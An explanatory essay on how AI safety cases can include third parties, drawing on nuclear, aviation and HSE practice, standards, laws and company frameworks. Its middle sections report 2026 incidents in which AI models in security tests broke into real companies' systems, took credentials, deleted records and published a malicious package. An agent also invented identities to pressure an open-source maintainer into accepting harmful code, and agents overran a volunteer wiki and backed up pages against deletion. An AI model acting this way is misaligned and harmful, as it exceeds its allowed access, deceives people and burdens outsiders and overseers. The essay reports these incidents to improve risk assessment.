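# Drawing the boundary of an AI safety case to include third parties

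## What a safety case is and where its boundary lies

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and chemical plants have written them for decades, usually to persuade a regulator to let them build or run something dangerous. Since 2024, companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have started to write them too.

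Every safety case has a boundary that separates the harms, people, components and time period it covers from those it leaves out. This boundary matters a great deal to third parties, the people who face a system's risk but neither run nor use it. Examples include a pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi and a stranger who receives messages from somebody else's AI agent (an AI system that acts through tools and accounts with little human direction between steps). Third parties have signed no agreement, may not know the system exists, and usually play no part in writing the safety case on which its approval depends.

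*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective states what must be true for the system to count as safe enough, often as a limit on the probability of some harm. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports those claims and can include test results, mathematical models and expert judgement. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds: the exact system, who gets access to it, which later changes would require a new case, how long the case remains valid and which uses the case excludes. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reader treats the system as unsafe until convinced otherwise.

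Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case for a large language model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to do harm on that scale, even if it tries. The evidence includes tests for dangerous capabilities, a report from outside testers, and a consultation with experts about which capabilities would be too dangerous. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, after which the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that this safety case would be adequate.

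A reviewer of such a case checks whether the smaller claims imply the objective and whether the evidence supports those claims. Neither check covers the choice of objective, which the regulator normally makes in regulated industries. Where developers choose the objective themselves, Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to judge it as well.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In other industries, safety had mostly meant obeying design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of its system as a whole. Safety cases spread to defence, healthcare, cars and high-rise buildings. They reached frontier AI in March 2024, when *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and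 colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues followed that October. The UK's AI Security Institute also made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies.

Safety cases are popular, but there is little empirical evidence on how well they work, as Buhl and colleagues concede. Most practitioners think they are effective, while critics say they create false confidence. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for a safety case that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

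### Four boundaries

At least four separate boundaries determine the scope of a safety case, and changing one does not change the others. Two people who disagree about the scope may therefore be disagreeing about different boundaries.

One boundary in a safety case separates the system's components from their setting. Clymer and colleagues draw it broadly, around what they call the macrosystem: all the AI models, ordinary software and people that the deployment needs in order to work and stay safe. For OpenAI's GPT-4, that meant millions of running copies of the model, the contractors who reviewed flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing the terms of deployment. Everything outside the boundary, such as users, online services and physical infrastructure, belongs to the setting. The developer still has to justify any assumptions about the setting. A component outside the boundary therefore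 appears in the case only as an assumption, and only if someone writes it down.

A different boundary separates the people whose harm counts from those whose harm does not. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains how it makes decisions, reports a common complaint that an assessment always has a specific population in mind and may therefore ignore risks to another. HSE thought that many such complaints rested on mistaken beliefs about how assessors work, and replied that a proper assessment frames the problem well and states its own limits. That is a fair answer to a charge of dishonesty, but it does little for the people outside those limits. HSE also expects less breadth from a company than from itself. A company's assessment covers the conduct of its own business, while HSE's can extend to effects on society. A developer's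 safety case is the narrower kind of assessment, and outsiders benefit from the broader kind only where a regulator carries it out.

The boundary of a safety case also depends on which kinds of harm it covers. Clymer and colleagues confine their framework to catastrophes, on the order of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues also concentrate on catastrophic risk, because the companies' own policies do. This focus takes in many third parties, since most of the people killed in such an event would probably never have used the model, but it leaves out smaller-scale harms to them. The harms covered can also depend on whether a model is deployed externally or used internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks from models that the company has deployed externally. For models in internal use, it applies only in some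 cases, to risks that arise when oversight mechanisms are circumvented.

The last part of the boundary is the period the safety case covers. Clymer and colleagues define a deployment window as the time during which the system operates under a given approval. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases have focused too much on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing, and that a safety case should likewise run from design until the operator retires the system. AI developers might study how the nuclear industry decides when the period ends. Under the policy in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the holder of a site licence stays responsible until the remaining radioactivity poses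 less than a set risk to the most exposed person, so the end of responsibility depends on the risk to an outsider rather than on the company's schedule.

A safety case can be sound within its scope and still omit a person the system injures. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that phones clinics to book and move appointments for its subscribers. The company adopts the objective from the sketch above, no more than a tiny chance of an event that kills 1,000 people, and supports it with a valid argument and good tests. The agent then cancels a scan for a patient who is not a subscriber but has the same name as one, and the clinic's software accepts the change. She misses the scan, and a tumour grows for months before a doctor finds it.

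Every claim in that safety case is true, and the reviewer who checked its logic made no mistake. But the objective covers only events that kill at least 1,000 people, so it excludes the harm to this patient. Adding non-subscribers to the list of protected people would not change that unless the threshold were also lowered. Even lowering it to a single injury would help only if the company also examined the clinic's software, where a check on date of birth might have caught the error. And if her illness came to light after the deployment window had closed, the company could have recorded no incidents for the year.

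### First, second and third parties

*Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations* (Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh, 2020) sets out the terms aviation uses for the people involved in a risk. The first party is the aviation personnel, who provide the service, and the second party is the passengers, who use it. The third party is people exposed to the risk for reasons unrelated to the flight, such as those who live near an airport.

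Drones change who counts as a third party. When two airliners collide, the people on board are first and second parties, and only people on the ground are third parties. A drone typically has nobody aboard, and if it brings down an airliner, the airliner's crew and passengers are all third parties to the drone's flight. The label describes a person's relation to one particular operation, so a passenger can be a second party to the airline and a third party to the drone at the same time.

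AI agents put people in the same double position. Someone who uses an agent to manage an inbox is a second party to the company that supplies it and a third party to every other agent that writes to that inbox. A firm that takes a developer's model, trains it further for its own trade and sells the result also has two roles, as the developer's customer and its own customers' provider. Whether it counts as a first or a second party depends on whose safety case is being considered.

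People are hardest to classify when someone else uses the system on them. Jiang and colleagues adopt a definition for drones in which a third party is someone who is not associated with the operation and gets no direct benefit from it. A patient whose doctor consults an AI model is arguably a second party under this definition, since the diagnosis is for her benefit. Yet she did not choose the model and may not know about it. An operator can also easily claim that people benefit, because almost anyone can be said to gain from a cheaper or faster service. For AI, it is safer to ask who runs the system and who uses it, and to treat everyone else exposed to its risk as a third party. A bystander is then a third party who happens to be present, like the pedestrian at the crossing.

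### Individual risk, societal risk and ALARP

A safety case that includes third parties needs a way to state how much risk they may bear. Safety regulators use two measures, because either one alone can miss a serious problem.

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills or harms one particular person, who is usually hypothetical. ONR considers the most exposed member of the public, who might be someone assumed to live on the boundary of a nuclear site. Aviation calculations assume an average unprotected person who stays permanently at one spot on the ground. Jiang and colleagues point out that the result is the same whether that spot is in a wasteland or a large city.

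Individual risk does not depend on how many people are exposed, so regulators also look at societal risk, the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one harms. A chemical plant can pose a very small risk to each of its neighbours yet be able to kill hundreds of them in one explosion. HSE treats societal risk as part of a wider class of societal concerns, which also includes the loss of public trust after a disaster. ONR includes evacuation, contaminated land and food bans among its societal concerns, so people can be harmed without being physically injured.

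HSE decides whether a risk is low enough by placing it in one of three regions, using a framework it first published for nuclear power stations in 1988. If a risk is in the unacceptable region, the activity is ruled out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are comparable to those that people regard as trivial in daily life, and HSE would not usually require further action. The tolerable region, between these two, covers risks that society tolerates in return for some benefit, provided that the operator assesses them properly, reviews them periodically, and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The numerical boundaries between the regions are different for workers and the public. In 2025 HSE was reviewing the ALARP guidelines it gives its inspectors, but said it did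 not intend to change the framework's principles.

ALARP is stricter than a plain comparison of costs and benefits. The Court of Appeal laid down the test in 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a hazard weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Between these extremes, the owner may have to adopt a precaution even if it costs more than its benefits are worth in money.

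The boundary of the safety case determines which harms count when a developer weighs a precaution under ALARP. In the clinic example, checking the date of birth slows every call. If harm to non-subscribers lies outside the boundary, the check prevents nothing that the company has agreed to count, so a developer could apply ALARP conscientiously and still reject it.

Applying the framework to third parties raises two difficulties. First, HSE calls a risk "tolerable", as distinct from "acceptable", when society as a whole is willing to live with it, but some of the people who bear the risk may never have agreed to it. Third parties may also receive none of the benefits HSE has in mind, which include jobs, cheaper production and convenience. Second, ONR does not use the framework for decisions about security, because the risk from an intelligent adversary who plans an attack is hard to estimate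 numerically. Some of the harm that AI could do to third parties would come from people who misuse it deliberately, and the three regions are less useful for assessing that harm.

### Why the line is hard to draw around frontier AI

At a chemical works, HSE can treat everything under one company's control within the site boundary as a single activity and assess its risk as a whole. The boundary is less clear for frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey, lists as an open problem how to determine boundaries consistently for systems that are modular, reused across contexts and embedded in complex supply chains.

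The boundary is hard to draw partly because models are reused. Other firms may train a general-purpose model further and use it in several unrelated sectors, so its developer cannot describe a single setting in which it operates. The roles of provider, producer and customer also overlap. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, suggests that an organisation establish which role it has, but companies such as Microsoft and Google are both providers and producers, and a customer who retrains a model starts to look like a producer. A finished product may also combine parts from several vendors. There are proposals for an "AI bill of materials", a list of everything that went into a system, but Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list such dependencies or to record who is responsible where two parts meet, and they warn of blind spots at those points. The invented patient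 lost her scan at one of them, between one company's agent and another's booking software.

Ziosi and colleagues classify this as a conflict with traditional risk management rather than a failure to apply agreed methods. Existing standards already call for organisations to identify affected communities and society at large, however, and the survey attributes the failure to engage these people meaningfully to poor implementation.

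## Listing who can be harmed without using the system

A developer has to know who the third parties are before it can limit the harm to them. Two standards, IEEE 7010 and ISO/IEC 23894, describe how to identify the people an AI system affects. Both extend well beyond users and leave the developer to decide where to end the list.

### The lists in IEEE 7010 and ISO/IEC 23894

In 2020 IEEE, an engineers' association, published IEEE 7010, a "recommended practice" for assessing how AI affects human well-being. IEEE ranks recommended practices above guides and below full standards. *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020), a paper by members of the working group behind the practice, describes the method. A stakeholder is any person or group the AI affects or might affect. The developer first asks what the system is, what need it meets, who its intended and unintended users are, who else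 might have a stake in it, and how likely its good and bad effects are. The developer then talks to stakeholders, for instance in interviews and focus groups, and revises its answers. For example, a company that sells AI to schools should expect to hear from students, teachers, parents and administrators.

The standard also has an example list for driverless cars, which Ziosi and colleagues report as including users, drivers, pedestrians, ridesharing companies, taxi unions, urban planners, parking enforcers, safety inspectors, transport regulators and disability advocates. The list omits ambulance and fire crews, whom a stationary car can block.

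The other list comes from ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023). According to Ziosi and colleagues, it includes an organisation's customers, suppliers, partners and "third parties" (here probably other businesses), as well as end users, regulators, civil society groups, affected communities and "society at large". The guidance also warns that using AI can "introduce additional stakeholders", so a list that was complete before an organisation adopted AI may be incomplete afterwards.

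IEEE 7010 and ISO/IEC 23894 differ most in how they treat harm to a stranger. IEEE 7010 starts from the affected person. ISO/IEC 23894 takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that defines risk as a departure, good or bad, from an organisation's objectives. A bystander's injury is a risk in that sense only if it affects one of those objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 does mention risks to individuals and societies, but each company decides whether to make their safety an objective.

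Neither list limits who counts as affected. An AI system might affect almost anyone, and "society at large" includes everyone, so a developer could satisfy either document with a list too broad to act on. Ziosi and colleagues add that such frameworks do not settle which effects to assess, whether on well-being, fairness, privacy or safety. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), separates "directly affected" parties from "other relevant" ones. The distinction is useful, but the clause on both groups takes up less than one of the standard's 39 pages.

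Listing categories of people also does little to show how harm could reach them. In the clinic example, the company could have listed "patients" without ever asking what happens when two patients share a name.

### Following each action to the people it reaches

A developer can close much of that gap by starting from the system's actions:

1. Write down every action the system can take with the tools, accounts and network access it has, including actions that its instructions forbid.
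2. For each action, name the person, organisation or machine that receives the effect first.
3. Ask who depends on that receiver, and who depends on them in turn.
4. Record the route by which harm would reach each of them.
5. Note any check along the route that could stop the harm, who carries it out and what it costs them.
6. Note the date on which the exposure begins.

In the clinic example, the agent's phone call leads the booking software to cancel the wrong patient's scan, which delays her diagnosis. Checking the date of birth could catch the error, but the clinic's software would have to require it. An engineer can test each of these links without knowing who the patient will be.

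A workable rule is to stop tracing when the effect on the next person is too small to notice, provided that the developer judges this for the whole deployment. One unnecessary form takes a council clerk a few minutes, but a million copies of the same agent could send more forms than the office can process. A check along the route is no reason to stop, because it may fail and the system also affects the person who performs it.

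A list made this way can serve as evidence in the safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, one of which includes the claim that the hazard analysis identifies all relevant scenarios. They call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater", and they give an untreated hazard as one example of a source of doubt. A reviewer can look for defeaters by starting with a kind of third party, such as hospital patients or the volunteers who run a website, and searching for any way the system could harm them. If the reviewer finds one that the developer missed, there are probably others.

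### Owners of other computer systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had entered the computer systems of outside organisations during a test. All three had used Irregular, a company that runs hacking exercises in which an AI model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The exercises were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but a misconfiguration left a connection open, and the models attacked real machines.

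The list should include anyone whom a system describes or holds data about, as well as people whose data it reaches, even if it never contacts them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar incidents, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real company's website. The model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The people in those records were third parties, as was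 the company.

Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to go further into its systems. It had not targeted the company and, as Anthropic points out, did not know it existed. A safety case could not have listed this company by name in advance, but it could have recorded the route by which the company was harmed, because a package published in a public registry can reach any machine that installs packages from it automatically.

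In the last of the three incidents, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and at first reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

Anthropic's search missed a set of test runs that the company found in August. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

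In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its AI models had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service, and said the company was still investigating (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). The model, Muse Spark, had also changed the other company's internal system, according to a report by The Information cited in ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

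Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in this case too, the fictional target had the name of a real company. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, and the public learned of the intrusions about four months after they happened. According to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026), Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that it caused them no damage. Even so, a company that learns of an intruder has to find out what the intruder saw and change its passwords, although it had no part in the test.

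The prompts in Anthropic's tests stated that the model had no internet access. A developer who relied on those prompts would have listed nobody outside the exercise, but checking the actual network connection would have shown that the owner of any system on the internet belonged on the list. Irregular attributed the incidents at all three developers to the same problem in its test environment. This was a common-cause failure, in which one flaw makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. Three lists made separately from the same assumption would all have omitted the same people.

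In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. But in September it concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and reckless in pursuing the task. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts real-world behaviour, but these figures are still a good reason to base the list of actions on what the system can access, since a model may not stay within the limits of its task.

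All of these intrusions happened before deployment, in tests that help a company decide whether a model is ready for release. A safety case limited to the deployment window described by Clymer and colleagues would not have covered any of them. Owners of outside systems are exposed from the moment a capable model first gets a network connection, and that is the date to write in the last step of the procedure.

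### People the system contacts, and volunteers

Irregular's tests were connected to the internet by mistake, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests to measure the models' full capabilities. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

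The most serious actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes to the code, and invented online identities to put pressure on one of them. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them or their AI tools to run harmful code. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but judged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

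A careful list includes this maintainer twice, first as the check that protects everyone who installs the software, and second as a person whom an agent tried to deceive and whose time it took up. A developer who records only the first role will regard the incident as a success.

Another group of volunteers struggled for longer. In September, Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, which had turned the site into a message board for agents. The site's moderator noticed the first spam on 2 June, and two weeks later the site was receiving thousands of edits a week. When the moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backups.

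The moderator spent at least a few minutes deleting pages every evening for six weeks, tens of hours in all, according to Business Today (2026). Even 20 hours over 42 evenings comes to nearly half an hour an evening, so either the work took much longer than a few minutes on many evenings or the total is too high. In either case, one unpaid person lost time that would not appear in any count of deaths, injuries or stolen records.

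DseWiki may not be the only site affected. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers who have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and nobody has independently confirmed many of them. On most of the newly found sites, the volunteers can read what the agents wrote but cannot tell which company was running them, so the site's owner does not know whom to complain to. A developer that waits for complaints will therefore undercount the harm. It will do better to search its own records, as Anthropic did.

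Larger volunteer projects can set rules. In February 2026, Wikipedia contributors voted 208 to 108 for a complete ban on text generated or edited with large language models, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026). The vote measures the opinion of people who chose to take part, not how much time they spend on machine-written text. Somebody also has to enforce a ban.

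### Public services, people nearby and the public at large

A court, council, hospital or complaints office usually has to deal with whatever arrives, whereas a wiki can lock its pages. The companies' disclosures mention no public service of this kind, so a developer has to estimate the burden from the service's own workload. Suppose each of a million agents files one extra complaint a year and a clerk needs ten minutes to read it. That adds about 167,000 hours of work a year, enough for roughly 100 full-time clerks. Even if every complaint is truthful and reasonable, the delay can harm people further back in the queue, such as a tenant whose urgent complaint about a gas leak waits an extra month.

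If a system can move something, the list should include people physically nearby. Driverless taxis are a familiar example. Anthropic has also opened a preview of a shared specification that lets AI agents operate devices in research laboratories and factories, where the people working beside those devices may never have instructed an agent. An agent that controls no devices can still affect people's surroundings, for example by phoning a utility and having the heating cut off at the wrong address.

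The public at large is the hardest entry to make useful because it can mean anybody. Asking what large numbers of people depend on without noticing helps make it specific. If the maintainer in AISI's test had approved the malicious code, it could have spread to anyone who installed the software and to the customers of any firm that built it into its products. An entry that names the open-source project and the people who rely on it gives an engineer something more definite to protect than "society at large".

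### A personal agent with a million users

Take an invented personal agent that contacts strangers on its users' behalf. It phones, sends email and files forms. It has one million users in a region of ten million people, so one person in ten uses it. The procedure gives a list that might begin like this:

| Action | Who receives it first | Who else it reaches | Route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones a clinic | Receptionist or booking software | A patient with the same name as the user | Cancelled scan, late diagnosis |
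| Phones the emergency line | Call handler | Anyone in the region who needs an ambulance | Longer wait for help |
| Phones a utility | Customer service | A household at a similar address | Loss of heating in winter |
| Emails an employer | Manager | The employee whom the email describes | False accusation, lost job |
| Emails a proposed change to a software project | Volunteer maintainer | Everyone who installs the software | Wasted hours, faulty code |
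| Files a complaint with a council | Clerk | Residents with urgent complaints | Delay |
| Files a form with a damaged attachment | The recipient's computer system | Other people whose records are on it | Lost or corrupted records |

Three accidents on the emergency line could kill people. The agent and all the figures for these accidents are made up for illustration. The frequencies cover all one million copies of the agent combined. For simplicity, none of the people killed is a user.

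| Accident scenario | Deaths | Frequency per year | On average, once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| False emergency report | 1 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Flooded regional emergency line | 10 | 0.0004 | 2,500 years |
| National outage of the line | 200 | 0.00003 | about 33,000 years |

An agent might make a false emergency report because it mistakes a scene in its user's film script for a real heart attack. The nearest ambulance goes to the user's address, and somebody else dies waiting for it.

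A faulty update could flood the regional line. If one agent in a hundred calls within the same hour, the line receives 10,000 extra calls, and ten people die because they cannot get through in time.

In the national outage, the calls overload equipment that every region shares, and the emergency line fails across the whole country. Many of the 200 people who die live outside the region where the company sells its agent, so a list that covered only that region would leave them out.

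## Deciding which kinds of harm the case must answer for

The harms on the personal agent's list range from a volunteer's wasted hours to 200 deaths in a national outage of the emergency line. The developer has to decide which of them its safety case will address. Researchers mostly debate this by kind of harm, such as physical, psychological or social. Lawmakers and AI companies mostly go by the size of the harm, and most of their thresholds are too high to cover the people on the list.

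### Physical, psychological and systemic harm

Safety engineers have traditionally tried to prevent physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft paper from a group based mainly at the University of York, argues that for AI, engineers should also prevent psychological harm, but not systemic harm.

The York group defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, a deliberately broad definition that covers everything from passing frustration to a mental illness that a chatbot has made worse. A system that annoys people can still be safe, because safety depends on whether the risk is acceptable, and a risk of mild annoyance may well be. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which regulates social media, provides a precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological". The group also adapts an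 existing engineering method, the bow-tie diagram. An engineer writes the unwanted event, such as abusive output from a chatbot, in the middle. The causes go on the left, with the barriers that might stop them, and the consequences go on the right, with the measures that might limit them.

Systemic harm is broad damage to communities, institutions or social structures, such as racial bias in access to healthcare or the erosion of democratic norms. Fearnley and colleagues object to including it on practical grounds. A safety engineer has to identify a risk, estimate it and judge whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms build up slowly and indirectly, are also shaped by politics and economics, and cannot be observed directly in a model's outputs. Fearnley and colleagues also worry that safety engineering would take on too much. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained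 that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

Several institutions and scholars had already argued for the wider meaning. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023, it listed a system's influence on democracy and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. That year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for an "expansive" definition in *Regulating AI in the UK*, covering structural harms, such as damage to democratic institutions, and harms further up the supply chain, such as poor working conditions. Also in 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that digital technologies without proper controls tend to serve the powerful and the profitable, which harms democracy, social justice and human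 rights. They considered protecting those values part of making advanced AI safe.

Part of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. The institutes, like Lazar and Nelson, asked what society should worry about under the heading of AI safety, while the York group asks what an engineer can demonstrate about one system. A government can take systemic harm seriously without requiring every developer to prove that its product causes none. But then someone else has to deal with that harm. If a safety case is the only check before a model's release, nobody has to consider the harms it leaves out.

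*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "safety" has spread to milder harms and to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The practical objection to covering systemic harm, that it is speculative and hard to measure, also applies to existential risk, because nobody can directly test for human extinction. A developer that excludes systemic harm on these grounds will struggle to explain why its safety case covers loss of control over a future AI.

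Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the wider meaning is an improvement overall. They count disputes within the field among its drawbacks. One benefit is that safety case writers now have to state which harms they address, why those harms matter, and for whom they have reduced the risk. The last of these would help third parties most. The paper also says that safety engineers already considered severe psychological injury, such as trauma, which makes the York proposal look less radical because its real addition would be milder distress.

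### Delay to an emergency service

The York proposal focuses on users. Its definition of psychological harm is meant to cover what users experience when they interact with an AI system, and one of its suggested controls limits how much they can interact with a chatbot. Such a limit would not protect an employee if someone else's agent accused them in an email to their boss.

The group's reasoning doesn't require this focus on users, and several of its examples concern other people. These include people whom automated systems wrongly accused of being in debt, and clinicians who may burn out because Dora, an automated telephone assistant, takes the easy consultations and leaves them the difficult ones. The argument for counting psychological harm would be just as strong if it referred to "people exposed to the system" instead of "users".

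Leaving out systemic harm is a bigger problem for third parties, because damage to a public service could easily be classed as systemic. Suppose each of the personal agent's million copies calls the emergency line by mistake once every ten years. The line would receive 100,000 unnecessary calls a year, or about 274 a day. At four minutes each, they would take up roughly 18 hours of call handlers' time every day.

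Few of the York group's reasons apply to this delay. The route to harm is short and takes minutes rather than years. An agent calls, a handler answers, the next caller waits, and an ambulance leaves late. An engineer can count how often the agent dials the number in trials, and the service can measure how long callers wait. Outside influences also affect the delay, since a government that cuts the number of handlers lengthens the queue, but they affect physical accidents too. A chemical plant's neighbours are in more danger if the local fire station closes. Considering one service and one waiting time would not overload a safety engineer either.

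The York group's reasons fit a slower harm much better. After a year of long waits, people might lose faith in the emergency line and drive sick relatives to hospital themselves. News coverage and politics would affect that loss of trust, and no trial of the agent would reveal it. "Systemic harm" can cover both the queue and the loss of trust, although a death in the queue is also a physical harm. A developer should therefore apply the reasons to each harm separately, whatever its label.

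### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses "systemic risk" in a different sense from the York group. In the Act, the term means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the risk must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

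The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers much smaller harms. An incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one death or to serious harm to a person's health. The definition also covers serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The victim need not be a user, and the word "indirectly" should also cover someone who dies because a false report sent the ambulance elsewhere. But the definition determines what companies must report after an incident, not how much risk they may impose beforehand.

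Companies that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sort each systemic risk into tiers that they define themselves, based on what a model can do and, if they wish, on estimates of risk. They then have to justify the remaining risk as acceptable, with a safety margin. The Code sets no numerical limit on harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion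 or theft if a human did it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The flooded regional line, with ten deaths, falls below both California's threshold of 50 and the threshold of 100 that New York's legislature passed.

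The national outage kills 200 people and could still fall outside SB 53. The agents that overload the line have built no weapon and committed no crime, and a faulty update may not count as a model evading control. Harm spread over many incidents also falls outside, because the threshold of 50 applies to each incident separately. An agent that caused 60 deaths in a year, one at a time, would never reach it.

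### What the companies count

These laws resemble the companies' own policies because such policies were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

OpenAI has two frameworks with very different thresholds. In the *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). Its threshold is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI mentions only deaths in the casualty figure, whereas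 SB 53 also counts serious injuries.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Harms to most of the agent's third parties would fail this test on severity alone, and a council's growing backlog of complaints would probably also fail on immediacy.

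The law can bring a harm back inside the boundary after a company has excluded it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in April 2025, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A year later, harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, was one of four categories in the framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. Even so, the company's risk assessment now covers a harm that the York group would probably call systemic. OpenAI's thresholds may change again, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

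Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, but gives no figures. The company deals with SB 53's thresholds in a separate document, and with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Anthropic says version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July and was still current in early December.

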